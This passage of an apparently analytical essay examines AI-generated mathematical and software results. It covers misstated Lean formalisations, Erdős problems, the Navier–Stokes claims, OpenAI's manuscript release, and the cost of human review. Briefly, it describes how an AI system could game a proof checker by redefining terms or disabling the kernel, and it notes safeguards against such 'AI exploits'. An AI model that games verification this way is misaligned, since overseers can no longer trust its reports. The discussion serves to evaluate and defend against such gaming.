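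*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses a strict version of this check. The benchmark asks AI systems to prove or disprove 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A program called Comparator keeps a trusted copy of each statement. It accepts a submission only if the theorem and every definition it depends on are identical to the trusted copy, the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and the whole proof passes a second kernel check outside the AI system's reach. A system therefore can't pass by redefining "prime" or switching off the kernel.

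Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox it runs in. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on Google DeepMind's collection of problems written in Lean, mentions a kernel exploit that has since been fixed. Even so, the check brings S, the probability that an accepted answer solves the problem as written, very close to 1. It does not raise I, the probability that the problem as written is the intended one, because Comparator assumes the trusted copy is correct.

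The paper uses "misformalisation" for a formal statement that fails to capture the intended one. An early definition in the collection, for instance, required all of a polynomial's coefficients to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its highest power are zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition. Any claim about all such polynomials would have been true because there were none.

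### The missing condition in Erdős problem 124

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester and co-author of the benchmark, runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems. Number 124 starts with a set of different whole numbers, each at least 3, such as 3, 4 and 7. Subtracting 1 from each and adding the reciprocals gives 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1 in this example. The question is whether a total of at least 1 guarantees that every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of the numbers in the set, which here means distinct powers of 3, distinct powers of 4 and distinct powers of 7. In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the problem to Aristotle, a proof-finding system from the company Harmonic, and within hours it produced a complete Lean proof.

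The problem's difficulty depends on whether 1 counts as a power. In two problem collections from 1997, Erdős worded the question so that it does, since any number to the power zero is 1. For the set 3, 4 and 7, the powers in order are then 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. By Brown's criterion, every positive whole number is a sum of terms from such a list if the list begins with 1 and each later term is at most 1 more than the sum of all the terms before it. The condition on reciprocals guarantees that the list meets this criterion. If the next term is x, the powers of any number d in the set that are smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Summed over the whole set, this gives at least x − 1, as the criterion requires.

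Erdős had posed a harder version in 1996, in a paper with Burr, Graham and Li. It excludes all powers below a chosen exponent, so the 1s disappear, and it requires that the numbers in the set have no common factor. For 3, 4 and 7 without the 1s, the same estimate gives only x − 4, which is too little for Brown's criterion. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's comment that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis". Aristotle's proof was valid because the theorem is true even without that hypothesis. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now lists the two versions as separate theorems and credits Aristotle only with the easier one.

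Nguyễn (2025) asked on a Lean forum on 30 November, in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, whether the result was a big deal. Forty minutes later the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm that the statement was right. About two and a half hours after that, Bloom answered that the proof was correct but solved the easier version, which was about as hard as a competition question. He suspected that Erdős had miswritten the problem. However, the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked that argument.

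The wording had stood for 28 years before those few hours. Bloom said he had put the problem on his site without trying to solve it. Google DeepMind's Lean version also contained an unintended extra hypothesis, which Aristotle's proof did not need.

### How often the statement is wrong

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest figures on how often AI systems answer the wrong question. In December 2025 the team ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini, on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and an AI verifier accepted 212 of them. Human mathematicians could mark 200 of these as right or wrong. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The other 50 relied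 on a reading that missed his intent and often made the problem trivial.

Among these 200 answers, S was about 0.32 (63 of 200) and I about 0.21 (13 of 63). *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system for turning research papers into Lean proofs, cites the 13 in 200 and claims that a complete Lean proof closes this gap. A Lean proof would have ruled out the 137 flawed answers, but the 50 misreadings could have passed. Feng and colleagues say that formal verification can't help with misread or flawed statements at all, which seems too strong. If an expert writes the Lean statement beforehand, the solver can't choose a convenient reading of the problem. But the expert can still copy a mistake from the source, as happened with problem 124.

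The 0.21 figure is probably too low for AI mathematics in general. Most of the misreadings arose because nobody had told Aletheia the definitions that Bloom's site uses, such as which of two operations "convolution" refers to. Selection also lowered the figure. The 50 misread problems were only 7% of the 700 but 79% of the correct answers, because problems that are easy by accident are among the first that a limited system can solve. Their share of correct answers should fall as systems improve. Bloom chose the conjectures in the 2026 benchmark for interest and difficulty and selected or reviewed their Lean statements. GPT-6 Astra has resolved five of them over repeated attempts, and Adamczewski and Bloom count all five as genuine resolutions.

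Statements that people write and review as Lean code contain fewer errors, but errors are not rare. The *Formal Conjectures* collection holds 7,559 statements, and its contributors have fixed 291 misformalisations. In 252 of these, the source was clear and the formaliser mistranslated it, for example by leaving out a condition or forgetting that Lean's natural numbers include zero. Another 23 came from conventions the source left unstated, and 16 from mistakes in the source.

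An audit of 100 of the collection's statements found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these were still valid problems at least as hard as the intended ones, and four were impossible to prove as written. The other three were weaker than intended, so a system could get credit for proving less than the problem required. Three in a hundred is a small risk, but the sample contained only solved research problems, textbook results and sanity checks. Errors may be more common in open problems, which have no known proof to test the wording against.

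A missing condition made Erdős problem 728 trivial. In simplified form, the problem asks for whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b both larger than some small fixed fraction of n, such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! and a + b exceeds n by more than a given multiple of log n. As published, it set no upper limit on a + b, so a = b = n works for any large n, because both products are then n! × n!. The corrected version also requires the excess a + b − n to stay below a larger multiple of log n, which rules out the trivial answer because its excess is n. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, wrote up a result for this narrow range from a Lean proof by GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle.

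### A prize problem with two readings

Experts sometimes disagree about which problem was meant. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning a smooth flow reaches infinite speed in a finite time. Charles Fefferman wrote the official statement in 2000 and gave four alternatives. Proving any one of them would settle the matter. Two of them, C and D, allow an external force to act on the fluid.

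OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a blow-up proof by an internal model, with a version in Lean. Raj's *What is Navier-Stokes, the 90-year-old maths problem OpenAI says it solved?* reports that OpenAI said the proof establishes C and D and that the force stays smooth while the fluid's speed grows without bound. The Lean statement comes from Google DeepMind's collection, with changes only to notation and similar details, so OpenAI did not tailor it to its proof.

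But Howlett (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts who worked on the problem had in mind a fluid with no external force. Nine days after the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that removing the force makes the blow-up disappear. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that "the Clay problem is settled", but that the main problem for the equations is not. The mathematician Diego Córdoba, whose earlier work helped develop the method, thinks including a force makes complete sense, since all known fluids are subject to one.

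Fefferman explicitly included the force in this statement, whereas problem 124 was missing a condition by accident. OpenAI's model answered the question on the official page, but specialists who wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without an external force still don't have an answer.

### Programs that meet the wrong specification

Software engineers can also use proof checkers. They write a specification, a precise description of what a program must do, and prove that the program satisfies it on every possible input. This removes the main weakness of tests, which cover only the inputs that someone chose, but it doesn't show that the specification describes what the engineers meant.

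Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The author forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. The faulty list patch that Yao and colleagues found, which turned [1, 2, 3] into [1, 2, 1] instead of reversing it, could pass in the same way. If the specification assumed that the new values always come from a different list, an engineer could prove the patch correct for infinitely many cases, but the proof would not cover the case that fails.

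Wrong specifications may well be harder to notice in software than in mathematics. An Erdős problem takes a few lines to state, and Bloom could check it against the papers where Erdős had posed it. A payment system's specification may run to many pages, and some of the requirements may be known only to its future users. The 3% from the audit of mathematical statements shouldn't be applied to software.

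### Catching a wrong statement

The main safeguard is review by someone who knows both Lean and the subject. Google DeepMind's collection requires this for every contribution, and outside experts audited the first set of problems before its release in May 2025. FeedBagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* quotes a mathematician's comment on problem 367 that Alexeev used Aristotle for the proof but wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits". The formalisation took two to three hours.

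Test lemmas are small facts that should follow if a definition is right. For the faulty polynomial definition, an obvious test would be that 1 + x has only odd coefficients, and it would have failed at once. Tests and basic facts about definitions make up 36% of the collection. Its maintainers also run automatic provers that try to prove and disprove the statements. When a prover succeeds surprisingly easily, a person rechecks the wording. When the maintainers inspect the results, they mostly find misformalisations.

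Another safeguard is back-translation, in which someone turns the Lean code into ordinary language and compares it with the source. Reviewers of the collection similarly use language models to check the code against the original text. Two people can also formalise a problem independently, and Lean can then check whether either version implies the other. This comparison matters because versions can differ in strength. For example, a proof listed on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, refutes one form of Erdős's conjecture on how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, but according to its notes, the result is weaker than another Lean version of the same refutation.

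Independent formalisations should catch slips in translation, but two careful people working from Erdős's 1997 wording would probably have made the same mistake about problem 124. *Formal Conjectures* doesn't estimate how many errors each safeguard prevents. The 14 faults in 100 statements remained after human review, so review alone is not enough.

### Whether precision makes mistakes easier to find

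A defender of formal methods can reply that a precise statement at least lets people find mistakes. Bloom could see what Aristotle had proved by reading the short theorem, without searching the proof for a hidden assumption. The corrections also last, as when repeated attempts to formalise problem 978 showed that it needed extra conditions, which its published wording now includes. Statements written in advance can also settle disputes. Formal proofs of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing question in algebra, used a statement already in Google DeepMind's collection, so the counterexample's discoverers could not have adjusted the wording to suit their result.

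This is an advantage over an answer in prose, where a reader may first have to work out which interpretation the solver chose. But finding the mistake still takes someone who knows what the statement should say, and often something has to make that person suspicious. The proof of problem 124 was suspiciously easy, but there was no such sign with problem 75. Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem, and outside experts pointed out only later that the published formulation wasn't the intended one. Bloom's site had copied it accurately from a paper in which Erdős himself had misstated the problem. Feng and colleagues found that the longest and hardest part of their project was checking whether the solutions were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problems. A stronger solver makes a misstated problem harder to notice, because it can prove a subtly wrong statement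 even when the proof isn't easy.

The advantage also applies only where someone can write the statement in Lean. Buzzard pointed out in November 2025 that Mathlib could not yet express the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another Clay prize problem, because it defined neither of the quantities that the conjecture equates.

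## Who chooses the problem, and what a correct answer is worth

A proof can be valid and prove exactly the statement its author intended, yet interest nobody. In the formula for expected value, a stricter check raises S and careful wording raises I, but W, the worth of a solution, depends on the choice of problem.

### What a score compares

A verifier checks only whether a solution is correct, so its scores don't measure whether the problem was worth solving. A system that settles a famous conjecture and one that solves a forgotten exercise both get a 1. School exam marks have the same limit, since they show which students did best on the same paper but not whether the school teaches the right subjects.

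In group relative policy optimization, the training algorithm from the first section, scaling a question's rewards by its importance has no effect. An attempt with reward r pushes the model by (r − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at that question. If a developer multiplies those rewards by the question's importance, w, the mean and standard deviation are also multiplied by w, so the push is (wr − wm)/(ws), the same as before. In the earlier example of two right answers in eight attempts, s is 0.43, so the push is about 1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If the question is a hundred times as important, the rewards are 100 and 0, the mean is 25 and the standard deviation is 43, and the pushes are still 1.73 and −0.58.

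Some algorithms skip the division, and then a larger w does make the model learn more from important questions, but only about how to answer them. The model never picks a question in this loop, so no reward can depend on how well it picks. Developers can favour important questions when they assemble the training set, but then a person makes the choice before training. To reward the model for choosing well, they would need a different verifier that scores how much a question is worth.

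Scores indicate how hard questions are for the system, but a hard question isn't always important. Though able people seldom spend decades on a problem without a reason, a problem can also stay open for decades because nobody tries it. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems that AI has solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until Bloom's website listed them, and that the solutions were simple modifications of well-known techniques.

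### Older versions of the point

By the 1930s, statisticians had named two errors: rejecting a true hypothesis and accepting a false one. In *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting* (1957), Allyn Kimball, a statistician at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, added a third, giving the right answer to the wrong problem. He had in mind a consultant who misunderstands what a client needs, but the error also applies to choosing a problem. A significance test takes the hypothesis as given, so a statistician can run it perfectly without learning whether that hypothesis was the right one to test.

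Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, argued in his 1986 talk *You and Your Research* that scientists who don't work on important problems are unlikely to do important work, however able they are. He described eating lunch with the laboratory's chemists and asking them what the important problems in their field were. Later he asked which important problems they were working on, and eventually why they were working on anything else.

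Hamming counted a problem as important only if there was a reasonable way to attack it, a condition people often leave out. He therefore excluded time travel and antigravity, despite their enormous consequences. By that standard, a stronger solver makes more problems important, because it gives people a way to attack problems they had sensibly left alone. This favours those who expect a great deal from progress on checkable tasks.

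William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians exist to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is one of several ways to do so. He drew on his own early work on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He proved a series of striking theorems, and within a few years mathematicians were advising students to stay out of the field because they said he was cleaning it out, though plenty of good questions remained. Thurston came to think that he had mostly given his colleagues answers when they wanted understanding.

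Nobody had doubted those theorems, and the problems were not trivial. If Thurston is right, a theorem's value in pure mathematics also depends on what other people can learn from it, so even a well-chosen problem may not lead to a valuable result.

### Twice as many problems, or better ones

The choice of problem matters more when problems differ more in value. Suppose a field has 1,000 open problems. Ten are worth 1,000 points each, 90 are worth 10 points each, and 900 are worth 1 point each. The top ten problems account for 85% of the 11,800 total points.

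A laboratory can make 100 attempts and succeeds half the time. If it picks problems at random, it solves 50 with an average worth of 11.8 points, for a total of 590. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the total to 1,180.

Suppose the laboratory keeps to 100 attempts but first hires someone to discard obviously dull problems. This person can't recognise the ten best problems and only throws out 800 of the 900 worst. The remaining 200 problems are worth 11,000 points, an average of 55, so 50 solutions picked at random from them are worth 2,750 points. That is more than twice what the laboratory would get by doubling its attempts. Even if the person also throws out five of the ten best problems by mistake, the 50 solutions are still worth about 1,540 points.

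The example makes the shortlist look better than it should, because valuable problems are often harder. The table's last column assumes that the laboratory solves only one in twenty of the ten best problems that it tries, but still half of the others.

| Strategy | Points if all problems are equally hard | Points if the ten best are much harder |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random attempts | 590 | 140 |
| 200 random attempts | 1,180 | 280 |
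| 100 attempts from the shortlist | 2,750 | 500 |
| Attempts at all 1,000 problems | 5,900 | 1,400 |

The shortlist is still the better choice in both columns, though by a smaller margin in the second. Its advantage ends in the last row, where every problem can be attempted, so nobody has to choose in advance and only a better solver can raise the total. Even then, someone had to write the list of 1,000 problems, and people without time to read every answer must choose which ones to read. The shortlist would also add nothing if all problems were worth the same.

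### Sixty-eight problems that one mathematician picked

The Erdős problems, for example, differ widely in importance. Bloom's site listed 1,217 in August 2026, 652 of them open. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, explains in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that some had become central to whole branches of mathematics, while others had never attracted much attention. It therefore had Bloom pick the 68 problems in the benchmark, about a tenth of the open ones.

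Bloom chose the 68 problems so that a human's solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He calls the selection personal and subjective, and seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), a favourite topic of his and of Erdős's. He estimated that only three to five of the many Erdős problems AI had previously solved were of this calibre.

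Each model had one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. At that success rate, Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000. Repeated attempts, often with larger budgets, brought the number Astra solved to five and the total cost to over $220,000. That averages about $44,000 per solution, although some of the money went to solving the same problems several times.

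These prices seem modest for problems that mathematicians have cared about for decades. Problem 1, which Erdős described as perhaps his first serious problem, dates from 1931. It asks how small the numbers in a set can be if every selection of them has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 works, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is only 7. Erdős conjectured that for n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2 to the power n. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2 to the power n. Two of four attempts succeeded, costing $405 and $1,384.

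According to the benchmark page, people or AI systems had solved 17 of Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release by OpenAI. The AI solutions count against the claim that AI solves only problems of no interest, but they don't show whether AI could have drawn up the list. Adamczewski and Bloom say that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma (an intermediate result) is often much harder than proving it.

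### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published that release, 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, on 6 October 2026. The manuscripts fall into 372 families, each of which may include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems.

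Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this may not be the model's success rate. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. If so, the 9% reflects both the model's ability and OpenAI's opinion of which answers were worth publishing. OpenAI also chose which problems to collect.

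Each answer cost little. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. The $10,000 for an Erdős problem is not directly comparable, because it includes failed attempts and every solution needed a formal proof, while OpenAI's average seems to cover only successful results.

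Leech and colleagues also tried to judge how much the results matter. By their count, OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. Ninety of the problems appear on a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, although AI models drew up that list. Leech and colleagues rate at least three results as being of the highest theoretical interest, at the level of a Fields Medal. If exactly three are, fewer than 1% of the families hold the most important results, much as in the invented example. That rating is the opinion of three commentators four days after the release, so it is weak evidence for any exact share.

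Correctness was still uncertain for many results. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42% of the results, OpenAI had withdrawn three, and Leech and colleagues noted nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

### How mathematicians valued the results

The strongest praise was for a result about the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis says that all of the function's non-trivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that none has a real part above 7/8, which is weaker than the hypothesis but far beyond what anyone had shown. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said on social media that the result would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal".

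Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, was enthusiastic about the release, but he writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knows of no direct practical implications of any of the results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, but the gain is so slight that he doesn't expect anyone to deploy it soon. He has no doubt, however, that if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas in all 372 papers, they would find new things to do with them, some of practical value. Most of the release's worth therefore depends on work that people haven't done yet.

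That work may be difficult. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He thought the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. He cared about the problem, so the choice of problem was not at fault. Some of the release may also be redundant. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* reports complaints from researchers who found that the release included work others had already done.

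Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, considers the release a turning point in the history of mathematics, according to the summary of his essay in News.at's *Mathematik und KI*. He also thinks that the papers are badly written despite some outstanding ideas, and that some are wrong. He wants journals to make authors explain why a result is interesting and how it connects with the rest of the field. He thinks choosing worthwhile problems could become more important than producing proofs.

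Others object to treating solved problems as the measure of progress. In September, before the release, 25 Fields Medallists signed a declaration that the companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark is detrimental to mathematics. Tao published it on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Three days after the release, he told an audience at Caltech that solving problems is only a means to broader ends. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, he called further blind optimisation of problem-solving "actively harmful". In The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), Jordana Cepelewicz, the mathematics editor of Quanta Magazine, argues that mathematicians often pose a problem because they expect to discover new tools and questions on the way to the answer, and that AI models go straight to the answer.

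These critics have something to lose, since their standing rests partly on solving such problems. But their argument is consistent with what Thurston wrote about his own theorems in 1994, when no AI system was competing with him. It is also awkward for the critics, because if the search is worth more than the answer, a machine's answer to a famous problem may be worth little to mathematicians but a lot to an engineer or physicist who only needs the answer.

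A proof can also become more valuable long after it is checked, even though neither the proof nor the verdict changes. In December, outside researchers found that one of OpenAI's AI-assisted proofs, about the minimum size of certain computer circuits, also solves a harder problem, which was not the main goal OpenAI had set the model. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, relaying a report in New Scientist, names Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University among those who noticed.

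### Two research questions and six days

Much research begins with a looser question than a famous open problem in mathematics, and the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that most tests of AI agents omit this work because they use narrow tasks that a computer can check. The alternative is to send AI-written papers to peer reviewers, who are overworked and inconsistent.

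Kirgis and colleagues tried a third method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good unpublished paper and ask the paper's authors to grade the result. The authors know the question well, and the agent can't look up their answer. The researchers did this for two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

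The agents did all of the engineering without human help, including writing the code and running the experiments. But they made no substantial progress on either research question, and the original authors rejected both results. A run with a second model on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

Two cases can't establish a rate, authors may judge an approach harshly when it differs from their own, and stronger models have come out since July. The result still matters because people had already chosen a main question that could support a good paper. That left the AI with a long series of smaller decisions, such as which explanation to test first and when to give up on one. A program can confirm that an experiment ran without errors, but there was no test for whether it was worth running. Poor decisions of this kind are a plausible reason for the failure, although the study was not designed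 to separate them from other weaknesses.

### Code that nobody needed

Software maintainers sometimes record why they reject a contribution. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents made to popular GitHub projects. Maintainers merged 71% of them, ranging from 43% for GitHub's Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex, which made almost two-thirds of the pull requests.

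The researchers drew 600 pull requests that had not been merged, balanced across the five agents, and read the discussions to find the main reason for each. They could still open 562. Nobody had properly reviewed 228 of these, so the discussions give no reason. The other 334 break down as follows:

| Reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| Duplicate of other work | 142 |
| Failed the project's automatic checks | 99 |
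| Unwanted feature | 24 |
| Incorrect implementation | 19 |
| Incomplete implementation | 15 |
| Other reasons | 35 |

Duplicates and unwanted features account for 166, compared with 133 for failures of the code itself. Automatic checks caught 99 of those 133, and the rest were incorrect (19) or incomplete. A duplicate can pass every test, since the code may be good and the only problem is that the project already has it.

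Some of the 166 cases have little to do with poor problem choice. Ehsani and colleagues quote a maintainer who closed one pull request because another had combined all the related changes, so the project still got the work it wanted. In one of the "unwanted" examples, the maintainer only asked for smaller pieces that would be easier to review. Developers normally start these agents with a request, so many of the redundant pull requests probably began with a person asking for something the project already had.

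A second study of the same collection found a smaller difference. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) examined 306 rejected bug fixes, leaving out Codex, and found no clear reason for 151 of the rejections. Eighteen fixes had been replaced by other pull requests and three were low priority, while 17 were functionally incorrect. Problem choice probably matters less for bug fixes because most projects want their bugs fixed, whereas a new feature may not suit a project. Both studies use pull requests from 2025 or earlier, when agents were weaker. As agents write fewer incorrect fixes, unneeded work should make up a larger share of what maintainers reject.

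### Leaving the choice to people

Someone who predicts automation from how easily work can be checked can accept all this and reply that people can keep choosing the problems while AI solves them. For much work, that is right. Bloom chose 68 problems that he thought important, and within three months a quarter of them had solutions. In the invented example, a good solver does far better with a mediocre chooser than when picking problems at random. Calegari even expects AI to make choosing more rewarding, because it makes new directions easier to try and so favours people with breadth and bold questions.

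The reply works less well when the choices come in the middle of the task. A person can hand over a conjecture and come back when the proof is ready. In the shadow evaluations, people handed over the question, but the agents still had to make six days' worth of decisions. A researcher could step in every few hours to decide, but then the work would go only as fast as the researcher could follow it.

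Another difficulty is that people learn what to ask by trying to understand answers. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, imagines outsiders telling mathematicians what they want to know and getting answers without the reasons. He argues that this can't work, because people who lack crucial understanding can't tell what they need to know. If he is right, leaving all the solving to AI would gradually make people worse at choosing problems. The argument draws on the history of mathematics, and nobody has measured the effect. Mathematicians also learn a great deal from theorems that other people proved, so the effect depends largely on whether AI systems come to explain their proofs well. OpenAI has promised to improve the exposition of its papers and to fund workshops on understanding the major results.

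Good problems may also run short. Erdős posed the 1,217 problems on Bloom's site over a lifetime, and OpenAI's model attempted more than three times as many in one evaluation. The Week reports that some researchers no longer state open conjectures at the end of their papers, to keep companies from collecting them. If that practice spreads, the supply of problems that experts have judged worth solving will shrink while the capacity to solve them grows.

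It also matters who chooses the problem, because the companies that build the models have their own reasons to prefer famous ones. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI says it set its model on the Millennium Prize Problems, and spent millions of dollars on computing, only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. Fame is a reasonable guide to importance in mathematics, where experts chose which problems to make famous, but it may be a poor one in fields without such a list.

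A company could also have a model attempt everything, without choosing problems in advance, and let people pick out the valuable answers later. OpenAI did roughly this with its 4,000 problems. Aaronson defends the results against a group called the Association for Human Mathematics, which complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work. He imagines G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who sent him pages of strange formulas in 1913. Nobody had asked for those either, and many turned out to be important. But Hardy first had to read them and decide they were worth his time, and later mathematicians spent decades proving the rest and working out what they meant.

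## The cost of human review after an automatic check

To find the valuable answers in a large set, someone has to read them all. The formula for expected value includes this cost as R. An automatic check lowers R by removing the answers that fail, but reviewers still have to judge whatever the check left out, such as whether a change fits the project or whether anyone wants it. They don't have more time for this when AI systems produce ten times as many passing answers.

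### Why cheaper work doesn't shorten the queue

Suppose a maintainer spends half an hour reading each patch that passes its tests and accepts four in ten, about the share in METR's maintainer study. The maintainer then spends 1.25 hours reading for each patch accepted. With ten hours a week, the maintainer reads 20 patches and accepts eight. If agents start sending 200 passing patches a week, the maintainer still reads 20 and accepts eight, and 180 go unread.

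The maintainer can accept more than eight patches only by reading faster, receiving better ones, or accepting some unread. Better tests improve the patches, but only in ways that tests can detect.

### The measurability model

Catalini, Hui and Wu model this imbalance across the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They number tasks from 0 to 1, with the hardest to automate nearest 1, and give each task i two costs.

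The first, c_A(i), is the cost of having an AI agent do the task. In the simplified version of the model it equals i/K, where K combines computing power with the knowledge that agents can reuse. A firm automates the task when the agent costs less than w, the wage for a person to do it:

c_A(i) < w

The second, c_H(i), is the cost for a person to find out whether the result is any good. It equals w × t(i)/E, where t(i) is how long the truth takes to emerge and E is the checker's experience. A compiler reports an error within milliseconds, but a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was sound. A firm verifies the result when this cost is below B, the most it will spend on checking:

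c_H(i) < B

Catalini, Hui and Wu treat any check that a computer can run, such as a test, as part of doing the task rather than as verification. Their verification cost, c_H, therefore covers only the judgement that remains.

A share m_A of tasks meets the first condition, and a share m_H meets the second. The measurability gap is Δm = m_A − m_H. A share s_v meets both conditions, so m_A − s_v is the share of tasks that agents do and nobody can afford to verify.

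In an invented example, there are ten tasks of equal size, the wage is $45 per task, and firms can spend up to $20 checking each task. An agent costs $10 for the first task, $20 for the second and so on up to $100 for the tenth, so firms automate the first four. A person can check tasks 1, 2, 3 and 9 for $5 each and tasks 5 and 6 for $15 each. The other four cost $90 each to check. Firms can therefore afford to check six tasks, but agents do only three of them.

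| Situation | m_A | m_H | Gap (Δm) | Agents do it, people can check it (s_v) | Agents do it, nobody can afford to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Agents cost half as much | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Checkers also have half the experience | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

At the starting point the gap is negative, yet checking task 4, which an agent already does, is over budget. Catalini, Hui and Wu acknowledge that the gap can be negative and that the risk comes from the quantity in the last column. When agents become cheaper, the verified share rises from 0.3 to 0.5, but the unverified share triples. In the last row, less experienced checkers take twice as long, which puts tasks 5 and 6 over budget. In the model, checkers lose experience because people learn to check work by doing routine work themselves, which agents take over.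 Halving the hours of practice eventually halves the stock of experience.

The widening gap depends mostly on the assumption that computing power lowers the cost of doing a task but not the cost of checking it. More computing then pushes m_A towards 1 while m_H does not change, so most of the conclusion is already built into the two cost formulas. The simplified model also holds w and B fixed, although firms would spend more on checking if the law made them pay for the damage their agents do.

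Two further assumptions may make the model's outlook too pessimistic. The model counts time spent waiting the same as time spent working, because somebody remains liable until it is known whether the work is correct. But an engineer may need only ten minutes of reading to find a fault that would otherwise surface after a year. The model also counts only verified agent work as productive, although code that nobody has read can still work.

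### A firm that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a mid-sized business software company when production jumped. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by adopting AI. The company measured progress by merged pull requests per engineer per month. It gave the researchers records covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and took no part in the analysis.

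The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. Part of the rise came from changes that affected everyone at the company, so He and colleagues also compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month. This more cautious comparison gives 1.46 times as many pull requests. Two stricter methods give average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual threshold. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

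The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so the extra pull requests were not just the same work split into smaller pieces. The added work included new features and bug fixes as well as routine maintenance. The researchers conclude that developers were not gaming the target, but say that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplished.

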